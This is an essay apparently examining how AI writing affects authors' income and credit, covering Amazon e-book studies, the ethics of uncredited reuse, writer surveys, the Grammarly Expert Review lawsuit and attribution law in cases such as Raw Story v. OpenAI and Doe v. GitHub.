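AI doesn't replace a paid writer every time it writes something. In March 2025 the academic publisher Taylor & Francis announced that it would use AI to translate books into English, focusing on titles with too few likely readers to justify a human translation, Publishers Weekly reports. If so, no translator lost a commission on those books. But the publisher decides which titles have too few readers, and once machine translation is cheap it has a reason to include more of them.

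Freelancers can also use the tools themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, a study of Bangladeshi freelancers who do this, cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. Whether this raises a writer's income depends on her clients. If they cut the fee for each piece by 40% because it now takes less time, she must find two-thirds more pieces to earn what she did before.

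Credit would hardly affect any of this. A shop's product descriptions don't usually carry a byline, even when a person writes them. Clients paid the writers for their time and skill, and would still have no reason to hire them if a chatbot credited every one of them.

### Two studies of books on Amazon

Books differ from commissions because an AI-generated book can add to the number readers choose from without replacing any particular human-written one. Two large studies have measured the effect of these added books, and they seem to disagree.

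Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted the e-books released on Amazon from 2020 to 2025. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 before chatbots to more than 300,000 in late 2025. The researchers also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through the AI detector Pangram. Hardly any books from before 2023 contained AI text, but the share that did reached 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

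Most of the AI books had few readers. The researchers had no sales figures for the full sample, so they used the number of customer ratings, which closely follows sales in other data. Books with no detected AI text averaged 81.9 ratings, and AI books averaged 5.9. Much of that difference arises because newer authors use AI more often. Among authors who published their first book after 2022, more than 40% of releases contained AI text, compared with about 10% for those who had started earlier.

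To see whether the newcomers drove out established writers, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books in eight narrower categories, from world history to fantasy. They followed authors whose first books appeared between 2010 and 2022, adjusting for how output normally changes over a career. These authors' output was steady until mid-2023 and then rose. According to the abstract of the latest revision, now titled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, their output without AI remained stable.

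Chakrabarty and colleagues also studied the earnings of the 14,419 self-published novels they had used in their comparison of rare phrases. They started with self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluded titles that never reached Amazon's top 1.5 million, and randomly picked 15,000 of the rest, sampling within each genre. Some had no usable sales data. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales and prices up to June 2026.

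| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | E-books in all categories, 2020–2025 | Self-published genre novels, January 2023 to March 2026 |
| Text checked for AI | 1,000-word previews | Full text |
| Measure of success | Ratings and sales ranks | Sales and revenue |
| Result for work without AI | Earlier authors' output held steady | Revenue per book fell in seven of eight genre groups |

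In the second study, books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but earned 11.3% of the revenue. Their share of sales grew, however, from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. To compare books from 2023 with books from 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues added up what each one earned from pre-orders and in its first 90 days on sale. For books with no AI text, revenue per title fell in every genre group except fantasy, supernatural and horror, where it rose by 35%.

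They call this dilution. The number of books is growing faster than the money and attention they compete for, so the average book gets less. They rule out the possibility that poorly selling AI books are simply pulling down the average, because their average excludes AI books.

The losses were larger where readers rely on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which lets members borrow as many books as they like. Books with no AI text had a lead over AI-heavy books in share of sales, and that lead was about 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with many Kindle Unlimited titles than in genres with few. The data don't separate borrowed books from purchases, though.

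### Does the fall in revenue stand up?

In the study, the catalogue of released books grew 38.3-fold in just over three years, but much of that growth follows from the starting date. The catalogue is a running total that begins in January 2023, so the first count included only one quarter's releases. Even if writers had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would have been 13 times as large by the thirteenth quarter as at the first count.

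Dividing 38.3 by 13 gives about 2.9, so the average quarter had roughly three times as many releases as the first. That is much closer to Reimers and Waldfogel's figures for Amazon's genre categories. The busiest month of 2025 had 3.1 times as many new romances as the busiest month of 2022, 2.9 times as many new mysteries and thrillers, and 2.5 times as many new science fiction and fantasy titles.

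Starting the count earlier would shrink the figure much further. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the US research organisation that published Reimers and Waldfogel's paper, gives monthly releases for all kinds of e-book from 2020. Adding them up suggests that about 3.5 million came out in the three years before January 2023. If the count starts in January 2020, the catalogue grew only about two and a half times between early 2023 and the end of 2025.

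The same problem affects the comparison of revenue per book. The number of books selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. But every book in the sample was new in the first quarter, and new books tend to sell best. Suppose an author releases one book every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. The average book earns $1,000 in the first quarter. In the thirteenth, 13 books earn $3,400 in total, or about $262 each, which is 74% less even though the market has not changed.

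The study's best evidence is its result for seven of the eight genre groups, which avoids this problem because it compares books over the same period after release. But the cause of the fall is still uncertain for three reasons.

Revenue per book rose in 2024 for all types of book, with and without AI text, before falling in 2025. The number of AI books grew throughout, so if crowding were the main influence on revenue, 2024 should have been worse than 2023. Crowding may do little harm until there are enough AI books, but the study can't test that with only one rise and one fall.

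A few hits among the small number of early books could also make revenue per book appear to have fallen by 2025. If the total of 14,419 novels is 38.3 times the number at the first count, the sample contains only about 380 from the first quarter of 2023, spread over eight genre groups. In a group of 100 books, one novel that earns $200,000 at launch adds $2,000 to the average.

The "no AI text" group may include books that do contain AI text, because a novel qualifies if Pangram flags none of its passages. Pangram's miss rate was 0.14% in its own tests, but an older version missed nearly all the passages from fine-tuned models. Since AI-heavy books earn less on average, a growing number of undetected ones would lower the group's revenue and look like losses for human authors. An undetected AI bestseller would have the opposite effect.

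#### What fantasy can and can't show

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue against a general slump mainly by citing fantasy, supernatural and horror. AI text reached this group last and least, and revenue per book with no AI text rose there. Dilution would predict this rise, but a fall in spending on all self-published novels should have affected this group too.

Still, this is one group out of eight, and a few years of growing enthusiasm for fantasy would produce the same 35% rise with or without AI. The study was observational, and the researchers accept that their comparisons show only associations.

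They also looked at genres month by month. Where AI-heavy books were rarest among new releases, books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the sample, compared with about 63% where AI-heavy books were most common. Some of this difference would occur even if AI-heavy books' chances of success stayed the same, because they would take more of the top places simply by making up more of the genre.

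Reimers and Waldfogel's results also make AI look less harmful. They found that the number of ratings for the typical human-written book stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025, when it should have fallen if readers had deserted human authors. But their figure covers every category from cookery to law, so it could hide a loss concentrated in self-published romances and thrillers. They also averaged the logarithms of the ratings, which reduces the influence of bestsellers, whereas average revenue depends heavily on them. Both studies would fit a market in which bestsellers sell less and ordinary books sell as before, or one in which readers buy as many human-written books at lower prices.

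On this evidence, self-published novelists who don't use AI probably earned less per book in 2025 than in 2023 in most genres. Competition from AI books is a plausible cause, but the study doesn't rule out other causes for much of the fall.

### How output can hold while earnings fall

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because one counted books and the other counted money. A novelist's earnings from new books are roughly:

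earnings = books released × revenue per book × author's share

Suppose a thriller writer released three novels in 2023 and earned $4,000 from each, for a total of $12,000. If she releases three more in 2025 and earns $3,000 from each, she makes $9,000, a quarter less for the same number of books. To earn $12,000 again, she would have to write a fourth, which is a third more work. Reimers and Waldfogel's method would show stability if she released three books and growth if she released four.

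Writers might have several reasons to keep publishing as their income falls. A novel published in 2025 may have been started in 2023, before its author knew what it would earn. An author halfway through a series has readers waiting for the next book. Many novelists would write for very little, as the median income of £7,000 suggests. Reimers and Waldfogel measured the combined output of authors who debuted at about the same time, so some could have stopped writing while others wrote more.

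Their data end in December 2025. If lower earnings do eventually make people stop, the effect could take years to appear.

Neither study followed an individual author's income. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured what customers paid, before Amazon's commission, and couldn't link the pen names of authors who use more than one. Some people also use AI to publish far more, so a novelist could earn less on each book and still do well overall. Of 385 authors who released further AI-heavy books after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. The highest-earning name had eight such books with total sales of $1.7 million.

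For a writer like Venn, the crowding may be worse than in fiction. Of the 30 categories that Reimers and Waldfogel counted, travel grew fastest, with 9.1 times as many releases in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022. It also had the highest share of AI text. History releases grew 2.5-fold. Venn's sales might depend partly on whether Amazon lists her work on ferries under travel or history.

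Listing full credits inside each AI book would not reduce the number of AI books on sale. A label telling buyers that a book contains AI text might do more, if enough of them prefer books written by people. Reimers and Waldfogel note that Amazon already requires authors to declare AI-generated text but doesn't tell customers. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that not telling customers helps AI books sell, though they have no data to test this.

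## Is a writer wronged when a model uses work without credit?

Suppose Marta Venn has never earned anything from her blog. A chatbot tells a stranger about the ferryman's log in the biscuit tin and doesn't mention her. She is no poorer, but she might still feel that someone has wronged her, and many people would call the answer plagiarism. Their argument has four premises:

1. The answer draws on the work of a particular writer.
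2. Anyone who uses work in that way has a duty to credit the writer.
3. Someone has failed in that duty.
4. The failure wrongs the writer, as well as misleading the reader.

If all four are true, Venn has a complaint against somebody. Each premise holds for some AI answers and fails for others.

### Whose work is in the answer?

People often object that an answer doesn't draw on a particular writer because each text contributes almost nothing to a model. According to *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early large model, on 700 gigabytes of text. A 100,000-word book takes up roughly 0.6 megabytes, less than a millionth of that. (The paper gives a share hundreds of times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 terabytes, and the same book would be about one part in 25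 million of that. A fantasy novelist in the study felt like "a little drop of water in a huge ocean".

But a writer's share of the training data doesn't determine how much she contributed to a particular answer. If someone asks for a romantic scene on a beach, the reply may draw a little on thousands of novels and not noticeably on any one of them. If someone asks what the Orrin ferryman wrote in his log, nearly everything in a correct answer comes from Venn, because nobody else has read the log. Scholars are expected to cite a source they relied on, however many other books they have read.

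The objection is stronger against payment than against credit. One writer in the same interviews thought that a fair price for a single contribution might be 23 cents, and didn't want the cheque. But an answer that names Venn gives her the same recognition however many other people's writing went into the model.

It is much easier to prove that an answer draws on Venn's work when the system fetched her page than when the model answered from what it learned in training.

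### When does a writer deserve credit?

*Automated plagiarism* (Martin, 2026) treats plagiarism as a breach of conventions about acknowledgement, which vary with the setting. A playwright who borrows "To be, or not to be" needn't name Shakespeare, because the audience knows the line. A biologist needn't cite Darwin whenever she mentions evolution, but she must cite a colleague's specific finding.

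Martin, of the University of Wollongong in Australia, distinguishes copying someone's words, paraphrasing them closely and taking their ideas. He adds a less familiar kind of plagiarism, in which a writer copies another author's references without having read the works. Chatbots can easily do this. If Venn's post lists the parish records and newspapers she searched, a chatbot might cite them without crediting her, and its answer would still look carefully sourced.

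People also ignore these conventions openly. Politicians read out speeches that their staff wrote, laboratory heads sign papers to which they contributed little, and celebrities publish autobiographies that ghostwriters wrote. Martin calls this institutionalised plagiarism. Usually a powerful person takes credit for a less powerful person's work, and few people object because it is normal practice.

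He suggests that society could separate settings where credit matters, such as scientific publishing, from settings where it doesn't, such as Google's AI summaries, whose readers, he thinks, aren't expected to care about the sources. This seems to conflict with his criticism of ghostwriting and ghosted speeches, whose audiences also don't much care who wrote them. Venn may still want credit even if a reader looking for the date of the last ferry doesn't care about Venn. A better reason to leave names out would be that no particular person deserves credit, as with the date of a famous battle.

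#### People learn from books without citing them

Authors Alliance, a group for authors who write for the public benefit, told the U.S. Copyright Office that training on people's writing is lawful in most cases, and that licensing schemes for such training would be unworkable and bad policy. Some writers defend learning from others on moral grounds. A professional novelist interviewed for *Creative Writers' Attitudes* warned against being too rigid about owning ideas, since "all art inspires other art".

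The comparison with human learning is a strong argument against any demand to credit every text in the training data. Writers don't list the novels that taught them to write dialogue. But people do name a source when they take something specific from it, and a historian who learned her craft from a hundred books still has to cite the one that describes the log. So the comparison doesn't justify an answer that repeats Venn's discovery without crediting Venn.

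Martin extends the comparison by pointing out that people are bad at crediting ideas. They read something, forget where, and later think of it as their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. He cites two studies of scientific papers in which references captured only a small fraction of the influences on the work. People often fail to meet the standard, but that doesn't make it wrong. We forgive a scholar who forgot her source, but we still expect her to correct the paper when someone reminds her.

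Martin says one difference between people and models is that people seldom write with someone else's text in front of them, while models routinely draw on others' texts. This is true of retrieval but misleading about training, because Martin wrongly supposes that models hold complete texts in databases. A system that has just fetched Venn's post is like a student with the book open on the desk, and its makers have the same duty to cite the post as the student has to cite the book. A model that produces a half-remembered fact from training is closer to the forgetful scholar.

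Several writers gave the interviewers another reason for treating people and models differently. A romance novelist said that her favourite book had shaped her own best book, but that it was "still coming through me", whereas a chatbot would only mimic her badly. This explains why writers resent a machine's imitation more than a student's. It doesn't by itself show that the machine's owner must name the writers, because the romance novelist apparently didn't have to name her favourite author either.

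### Who should have named her?

Even if Venn deserved credit, leaving it out was a wrong only if a person or company had a duty to give it. Plagiarism usually means passing off someone's work as one's own, and a language model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. On this view, which Martin attributes to the legal scholars Lemley and Ouellette, only people can plagiarise, so a student who hands in a chatbot's essay is the plagiarist.

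Martin accepts that this is reasonable but prefers to call the model a plagiariser as well. He borrows from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats objects, such as door-closers, as participants in social life. He argues that if a program's output matches what human plagiarists produce, it is useful to describe the program in the same way. He calls the result automated plagiarism. The student then plagiarises from a plagiariser, like a politician who delivers a speech that the speechwriter stole.

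The label fairly describes some AI text, but it doesn't give Venn anyone to complain to, because nobody can hold a program to a duty. The lack of intent also matters less, since universities commonly penalise careless copying as well as deliberate copying. The question is whether some person or company failed to take reasonable care.

The user's responsibility depends on what she does with the answer. She presents it as her own if she publishes it under her name, but not if she only reads it. Not knowing the source is a poor excuse for publishing it, because she knew she hadn't written it. Alex Preston, whose review in the *New York Times* contained phrases from Christobel Kent's review, is a clear case. He may not have known whose phrases they were, but he could have found out before he signed the piece.

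The company's responsibility depends on what it could have done. Strauss and colleagues' comparison of search tools suggests that leaving out the source of a fetched page is largely a design choice. A company that fetches Venn's post, uses her discovery and omits the link has therefore failed to take reasonable care.

When a model answers from training, the company usually can't tell whose work lies behind a sentence, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. So for many individual sentences, nobody has broken a duty of credit. A writer can still reasonably object that the company chose to build a product with this limitation and, in some cases, removed the bylines beforehand. But her objection is then mainly that the company used her work on those terms without asking, which is a complaint about consent.

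### Do writers want their names there?

Martin says that paying a ghostwriter doesn't stop the arrangement from being plagiarism. He compares it with essay mills, which sell essays to students and which nobody excuses just because they pay their staff. He is right that the student cheats, but she cheats her teachers and classmates, not the mill's employee, who agreed to the deal. Missing credit can therefore deceive readers without wronging the writer, and whether it does wrong her depends a good deal on what she agreed to and would have wanted.

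In the summer of 2024 the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for British writers when others reuse their work, surveyed its members about AI. Its report, *A Brave New World?*, is based on 13,574 responses, about 3% of them from people who represent a writer's estate. A 2026 report by the Society of Authors and its partners has almost the same title.

| What ALCS asked about AI training | Answered yes |
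|---|---|
| Should anyone training a model on your work ask permission? | 91% |
| Would you want credit? | 87% |
| Would you want payment even without credit? | 96% |
| Would you want compensation for past use? | 92% |
| Are you concerned about the use of your work for training? | 71% |
| Are you concerned about AI copying your style? | 71% |

Respondents were volunteers, and ALCS wants to sell licences for AI use on their behalf, so the true percentages for British writers may be lower. But the majorities are so large that only a very lopsided sample would reverse the result. Concern about training was lowest among academics, at 68%, and highest among journalists and scriptwriters, at 82%.

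The table doesn't show that writers care more about money than about credit, because ALCS didn't ask them to choose between the two. A writer who wants both will say yes to payment "even if you weren't credited" without being willing to give up credit for money. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* concludes from the figures that authors would not necessarily oppose training if they gave permission and got payment and credit. But a writer who thinks a company should ask her permission may intend to refuse.

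Only 308 people, or 2%, said they wouldn't want credit. Some thought credit was pointless when a model trains on so many writers, and one thought that anyone, "or anything", should be free to read and learn from any author. Others wanted to keep their names away from AI because they couldn't control the quality of what it produced.

#### Giving up pay for credit

In *What's a Name Worth?*, Sprigman, Buccafusco and Burns (2013) studied photographers rather than writers. Each photographer entered a picture in a contest that offered $1,000 for the best of 100 photographs, then stated the lowest price at which they would sell their chance of the prize.

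The researchers randomly assigned the photographers to three groups. In the first, a seller whose picture later won got only the sale price. In the second, a major website would publish the winning picture without the photographer's name. In the third, the website would publish it with the name. Photographers who valued publication or credit should therefore have accepted less money for their chance of winning in the groups that offered it.

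| If the picture won after the sale | Average price asked by casual photographers | Average price asked by professionals and serious amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| No publication | $177 | $440 |
| Publication without a name | $227 | $339 |
| Publication with a name | $132 | $235 |

The professionals and serious amateurs asked for nearly half as much, $205 less, when the sale came with publication under their names than when it came with no publication. That difference combines the effects of being published and being named. The name alone accounts for about $104 of it, the gap between the $339 they asked for publication without credit and the $235 they asked for publication with it. That gap could be due to chance, since this part of the experiment had only 77 photographers.

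Casual photographers asked for $94 less when their work would be published with their names than when it would be published anonymously, a result on the edge of statistical significance. They also asked for more money when their work would be published anonymously than when it wouldn't be published at all. That difference could also be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if people dislike having their work published without their names.

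The dollar amounts are a poor guide to market prices. A one-in-100 chance of $1,000 is worth $10 on average, and every group asked for at least 13 times that, largely because the photographers were far too optimistic about winning. The comparisons between groups are more useful. They give reasonable evidence that creators will give up money to appear in public under their own names, and weaker evidence about how much they value the name by itself.

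In another experiment, Sprigman and colleagues found that people who started out with a right to credit valued it about four times as much as people who had to bargain for it. A journalist who has always had a byline may therefore mind losing it much more than a company would guess from what writers will pay to get one.

Martin hopes that AI will prompt society to stop relying on individual credit altogether. He raises the possibility of a guaranteed income for everyone, with all creative work free for anyone to use. That would address people's need for credit to bring in work, but if the photographers are any guide, it might not satisfy those who also want recognition.

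#### Writers who don't mind

Some of the 33 writers interviewed for *Creative Writers' Attitudes* were pleased that models might learn from them. A novelist who had never used a chatbot found it incredible to influence "the way this machine thinks" and considered this more likely to earn a place in history than an encyclopedia entry. A poet liked the idea of contributing to the future. Two writers from under-represented racial groups wanted their work included because they thought the models needed more diversity. However, a Black writer feared that models would blend such work into a supposedly universal art that mainly served white people.

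If a writer gladly offers her work and doesn't mind going uncredited, leaving out her name doesn't wrong her. But her consent covers only her own work, and writers may not be free to refuse. An engineer told Kyi and colleagues that employees couldn't really stop their company from training on their code. Some interviewees also said their answer would change as the tools improved. One software engineer was fairly comfortable for the moment but would become much more reluctant once a model could threaten his job prospects. Someone who gave permission in 2024 might therefore not give it now.

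People also care more about some of their work than others. Several of Kyi and colleagues' interviewees accepted training on what they made for an employer but not on personal projects, for which even payment might not be enough. Likewise, Venn might not mind a chatbot learning from her museum leaflets but be furious about the ferryman.

Some creators may respond by sharing less. *Creative Writers' Attitudes* cites research finding that image generators discouraged visual artists from posting their work online, which made it harder for them to find an audience. One of the writers interviewed wanted to share work with people but was "not ready" to put even a little of it "into the algorithm". If enough writers felt the same way, readers would lose work they would otherwise have seen, whether or not the writers' moral complaint was justified.

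### Four kinds of reuse

Suppose a chatbot reproduces all 37 words of Venn's paragraph about the ferryman. The source can be identified from the words, and almost every convention of writing requires credit for a copied paragraph. If the system fetched her page, the company should have named her. If the model had memorized the paragraph, the company might not have known that the answer contained it. In either case, anyone who publishes the paragraph as their own wrongs Venn, and so does the company if it learns of the copy and does nothing.

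A paraphrased argument can deserve credit just as much. Suppose Venn argues that the ferry company deliberately kept quiet because it would lose its landing rights if the ferryman's post fell vacant. A chatbot offers this explanation in new words, and a student puts it in an essay. If only Venn has made the argument, she has lost credit for the most original part of her work. New wording only makes the borrowing harder to discover, as it did when the AI-written research proposal repeated Zhen Lin's method under different terms. But another historian, or a model given the same company records, could reach the same conclusion independently, so the complaint is sound in principle but often hard to prove.

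Credit is less clearly owed for a fact that a journalist was the first to report. Suppose a local reporter finds that the council has secretly sold the old Orrin landing to a developer. Nobody owns that fact, and within a year everyone in town may know it. One test is whether people would still have good reason to believe it if she withdrew her story. If they wouldn't, the claim rests on her work, and an answer that repeats it should name her, partly so that readers can judge how far to trust it. This holds even if ten websites have copied her story. Once the council has published the contract, her claim to credit is much weaker, although a history of the affair should still mention her.

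Martin proposes paying journalists more for each story instead of bothering with copyright, since the fees seldom reach them. That would reward the reporter, but readers of the chatbot's answer still wouldn't know who had found out about the sale or how.

The argument applies poorly to a living novelist's style. One respondent to the ALCS survey compared a writing style to a fingerprint, and a writer in the interviews objected that Cormac McCarthy had spent his whole life developing a voice that anyone can now request in a sentence. The source is often easy to identify, because the user has typed in the novelist's name. But writers have always imitated each other, and few people think an imitator must credit the original writer in every story. The writers interviewed accepted that students would mimic them.

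Writers' worries about style are mostly about competition and consent. The fantasy novelist quoted earlier would consider allowing training if nobody could use the model to compete with them, but thought that impossible to guarantee. Naming the novelist wouldn't help and might make matters worse, since "in the style of" followed by a famous name is a good way to sell an imitation. A novelist may well have a legitimate complaint about competition or consent, but not about missing credit.

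### When the name is there and the work isn't

In August 2025 Grammarly, a widely used program that corrects writing, added a feature called Expert Review. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* reports that the feature's AI-generated comments appeared to come from a well-known writer or academic, chosen to suit the subject. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*, the names ranged from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to obscure academics, some of them dead. None of these people appears to have given permission.

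The journalist Julia Angwin was one of the people named. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in New York on 11 March, accuses Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, of misusing the names and identities of hundreds of people. Superhuman withdrew its Expert Review feature. Angwin said the edits attributed to her made sentences worse, and LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026) quotes her as calling it appalling to have her name on "terrible advice".

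Expert Review put Angwin's name beside advice she hadn't written, without her agreement. In *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, Schneider (2026) distinguishes copyright, which concerns the copying of someone's work, from the right of publicity, which concerns the use of someone's identity. There is a similar moral difference between plagiarism, which takes a writer's work and drops her name, and Expert Review's use of writers' names to sell work they hadn't done.

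The case also sets a limit on how AI companies should give credit. If the system really used a post by Marta Venn, "This answer draws on a post by Marta Venn" accurately credits her. But putting "Marta Venn suggests" in front of a sentence that the model made up would make her appear to endorse words she has never seen. Some of the ALCS respondents who refused credit feared this. Writers can reasonably want both accurate credit for what they wrote and a veto over any use of their names that goes further.

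## Does the law entitle writers to credit?

Most countries give writers a legal right to be named, but it covers only some of the ways an AI answer can draw on their work. The right comes from the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty with more than 180 member countries. Since 1928 its Article 6bis has let an author claim authorship of her work and object to changes that would harm her honour or reputation, even after she has sold the copyright. Lawyers call these moral rights, to distinguish them from the economic rights an author can sell.

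France and Germany apply Article 6bis generously. In France the right to one's name never expires, an author can't sign it away, and her heirs can enforce it after her death. In Germany an author decides whether her name appears on her work and in what form, and the right lasts as long as the copyright, 70 years after her death. British law is weaker. A writer must first assert the right in writing, which is why British books carry a line about it near the front. A staff journalist can't enforce it against her employer or anyone acting with the employer's permission, so an AI company with a licence from a newspaper wouldn't have to credit the newspaper's reporters.

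The Berne Convention lets people quote published work within the limits of fair practice, but they must mention the source, and the author's name if it appears there. EU law has a similar rule, with an exception where naming the source turns out to be impossible. An AI company would surely rely on that exception for a sentence its model had memorized, but it could hardly do so for a page its system had just fetched.

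If Marta Venn lived in Paris, moral rights would give her a good claim against a chatbot that repeated her 37 words about the ferryman without her name. If it paraphrased her closely and kept her joke, the outcome would depend on whether a judge thought it had taken enough of her expression. She would have no claim over the fact of the logbook or the story about the signalman, because moral rights, like copyright, protect particular works and do not cover facts or style.

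### Why American writers have no general right

The United States joined the Berne Convention only in 1989. Congress decided then that existing American law, including the rules on defamation and unfair competition, protected authors well enough. Other countries have little power to challenge that decision. Members of the World Trade Organization can bring complaints against each other's copyright laws under its agreement on intellectual property, but the agreement leaves out Article 6bis.

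In 1990 Congress created a right to credit, but only for visual artists. The Visual Artists Rights Act covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs made for exhibition, and only originals or signed and numbered editions of 200 copies or fewer. It expressly excludes books, newspapers and magazines.

For a while, writers could try to get credit through trademark law, which forbids false statements about the origin of goods. The Supreme Court mostly ended this in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had let the copyright lapse on a television series about the Second World War, and Dastar copied the tapes, edited them and sold them as its own without mentioning Fox. The Court held that the "origin" of the goods meant the maker of the physical tapes, which was Dastar. On the same reasoning, the origin of a chatbot's answer is the company that produces the answer, regardless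 of who wrote the sentences in it.

In *The New Art Forgers*, Geddes uses the Court's two practical worries to explain why a general duty of credit is so hard to write. The first was that the duty would have no end. A company selling the film *Carmen Jones* might have to credit MGM, then Oscar Hammerstein, who wrote the musical, then Bizet, who wrote the opera, and finally Mérimée, who wrote the novel. Justice Scalia compared this to a search for "the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". The second was that a company might also break the law by giving credit, if the credit seemed to imply endorsement of the product. Grammarly's use of Julia Angwin's name suggests that the second worry was reasonable. The first is less convincing when a system has just fetched Venn's post, because the system can name her without searching for anything.

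### A law against removing the byline

The nearest thing to a duty of credit in American law is section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, its author's name, its copyright notice and its licence terms. To win under the part of the section that matters most here, a writer must prove three things:

1. Her work carried this information. Venn's post does if her name is on it.
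2. Somebody intentionally removed the information without permission, or distributed copies knowing that it was missing.
3. That person knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would help someone to infringe copyright or conceal an infringement.

The third is often the hardest to prove. A developer that deletes bylines along with menus and other repetitive text can say that it only wanted cleaner data. And if the copying was lawful, there is no infringement to conceal. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, the US defence that allows some copying without permission. Two days later he rejected their section 1202 claim for that reason.

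Section 1202 still attracts publishers because it allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation and doesn't require the plaintiff to have registered the work. An ordinary copyright suit over an American work does require registration, which is a burden for a news site like Raw Story, which publishes 40 to 60 articles a day. If a court treated each article as one violation, a claim over 10,000 articles would be worth at least $25 million.

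Authors Alliance held a workshop on section 1202 in February 2026 and reports that many participants thought the section was a poor tool for getting credit. They said Congress was worried about mass piracy through perfect digital copies and wrote the section badly. They feared that claims that are easy to bring and expensive to fight would ruin small AI developers, while large ones would pay and continue as before. Authors Alliance had filed a brief supporting the AI companies in one of the main cases.

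#### The news publishers

The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024 over the removal of authors' names, titles and copyright notices from thousands of articles used to train ChatGPT. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case that November because the sites lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to have suffered a concrete harm. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now*, she was not convinced that removing a name from a copy that nobody sees resembles any harm courts have traditionally recognised.

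On 4 December 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, set that judgment aside and told the lower court to let the publishers amend their complaint. Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own victory, explains that the judges accepted its argument about text extraction, the process it says stripped out the information. Extraction involved making unauthorised copies of the articles, a harm that courts have long recognised. The ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

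*US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a two-to-one vote. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the bylines in. For writers interested in credit, his objection matters more than the result, because the publishers got back into court over the copying of their articles, and the majority did not decide whether losing the byline is an injury in itself.

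The Intercept, another news organisation, brought a similar case. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc v Open AI Inc* (2025) reports that the judge allowed the claim that OpenAI removed the information to proceed. The judge dismissed the claim that OpenAI had distributed articles without it, along with every claim against Microsoft.

#### The programmers

Programmers tested a different argument, based on the licences under which many of them share code on the website GitHub. These licences let anyone reuse the code if they include the author's name and copyright notice. Microsoft owns GitHub, and its AI tool Copilot learned from that code. The programmers complained that Copilot sometimes produced their code almost word for word without the notices.

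The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled against the plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* on 16 September 2026. Writing for the court, Judge Miller (2026) accepted that they had standing because they faced a substantial risk of injury. But he held that Copilot doesn't "remove or alter" anything, because it writes new code that never had a notice on it.

This is a natural reading of the word "remove". Someone who photocopies Venn's post with her name covered has removed the name, but a model that produces the same paragraph one token at a time has no name to take away. Calling the result a new work is odder, since the complaint gives examples that are "essentially verbatim". If the developer stripped out the name before training, a writer who wants to use section 1202 would do better to challenge that step. The programmers tried to, but the court refused to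 consider the argument because they hadn't raised it properly. So the Ninth Circuit's ruling against claims about outputs is compatible with the Second Circuit's decision to let a claim about training go ahead.

The ruling did not affect the programmers' two claims for breach of contract. Such claims may suit writers better, because a licence that requires attribution creates a direct duty to name somebody. Creative Commons licences also create this duty, but only for writers who chose one, and only where the AI company needs a licence to use the work.

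Before the ruling, the two sides argued over whether section 1202 applies only to identical copies. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, told the court that such a limit would excuse removing names on a massive scale. The trade group CCIA (2025) replied that dropping the limit would turn a narrow law against piracy into a "super-copyright". Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as a win for programmers and internet users.

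#### Would a win bring credit?

Raw Story and AlterNet asked for damages and for an order that OpenAI remove their articles, not for bylines in ChatGPT's answers. Even an order to keep writers' names in the training data might do little for credit, since a model trained on "by Marta Venn" beside her text could still use the facts without naming her.

Keeping authors' names in training data could also backfire. At the Authors Alliance workshop, participants described a model trained on Icelandic books with the authors' names left in. The model became very good at imitating particular authors on request, which those authors did not want. Participants generally thought that credit should be given when a system writes its answer.

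### What copyright cases about outputs can do

Copyright lets its owner control copying, and a writer can use that control to bargain for credit. The leading European case on AI outputs is *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, a German society that collects fees for composers and lyricists, sued over nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple requests.

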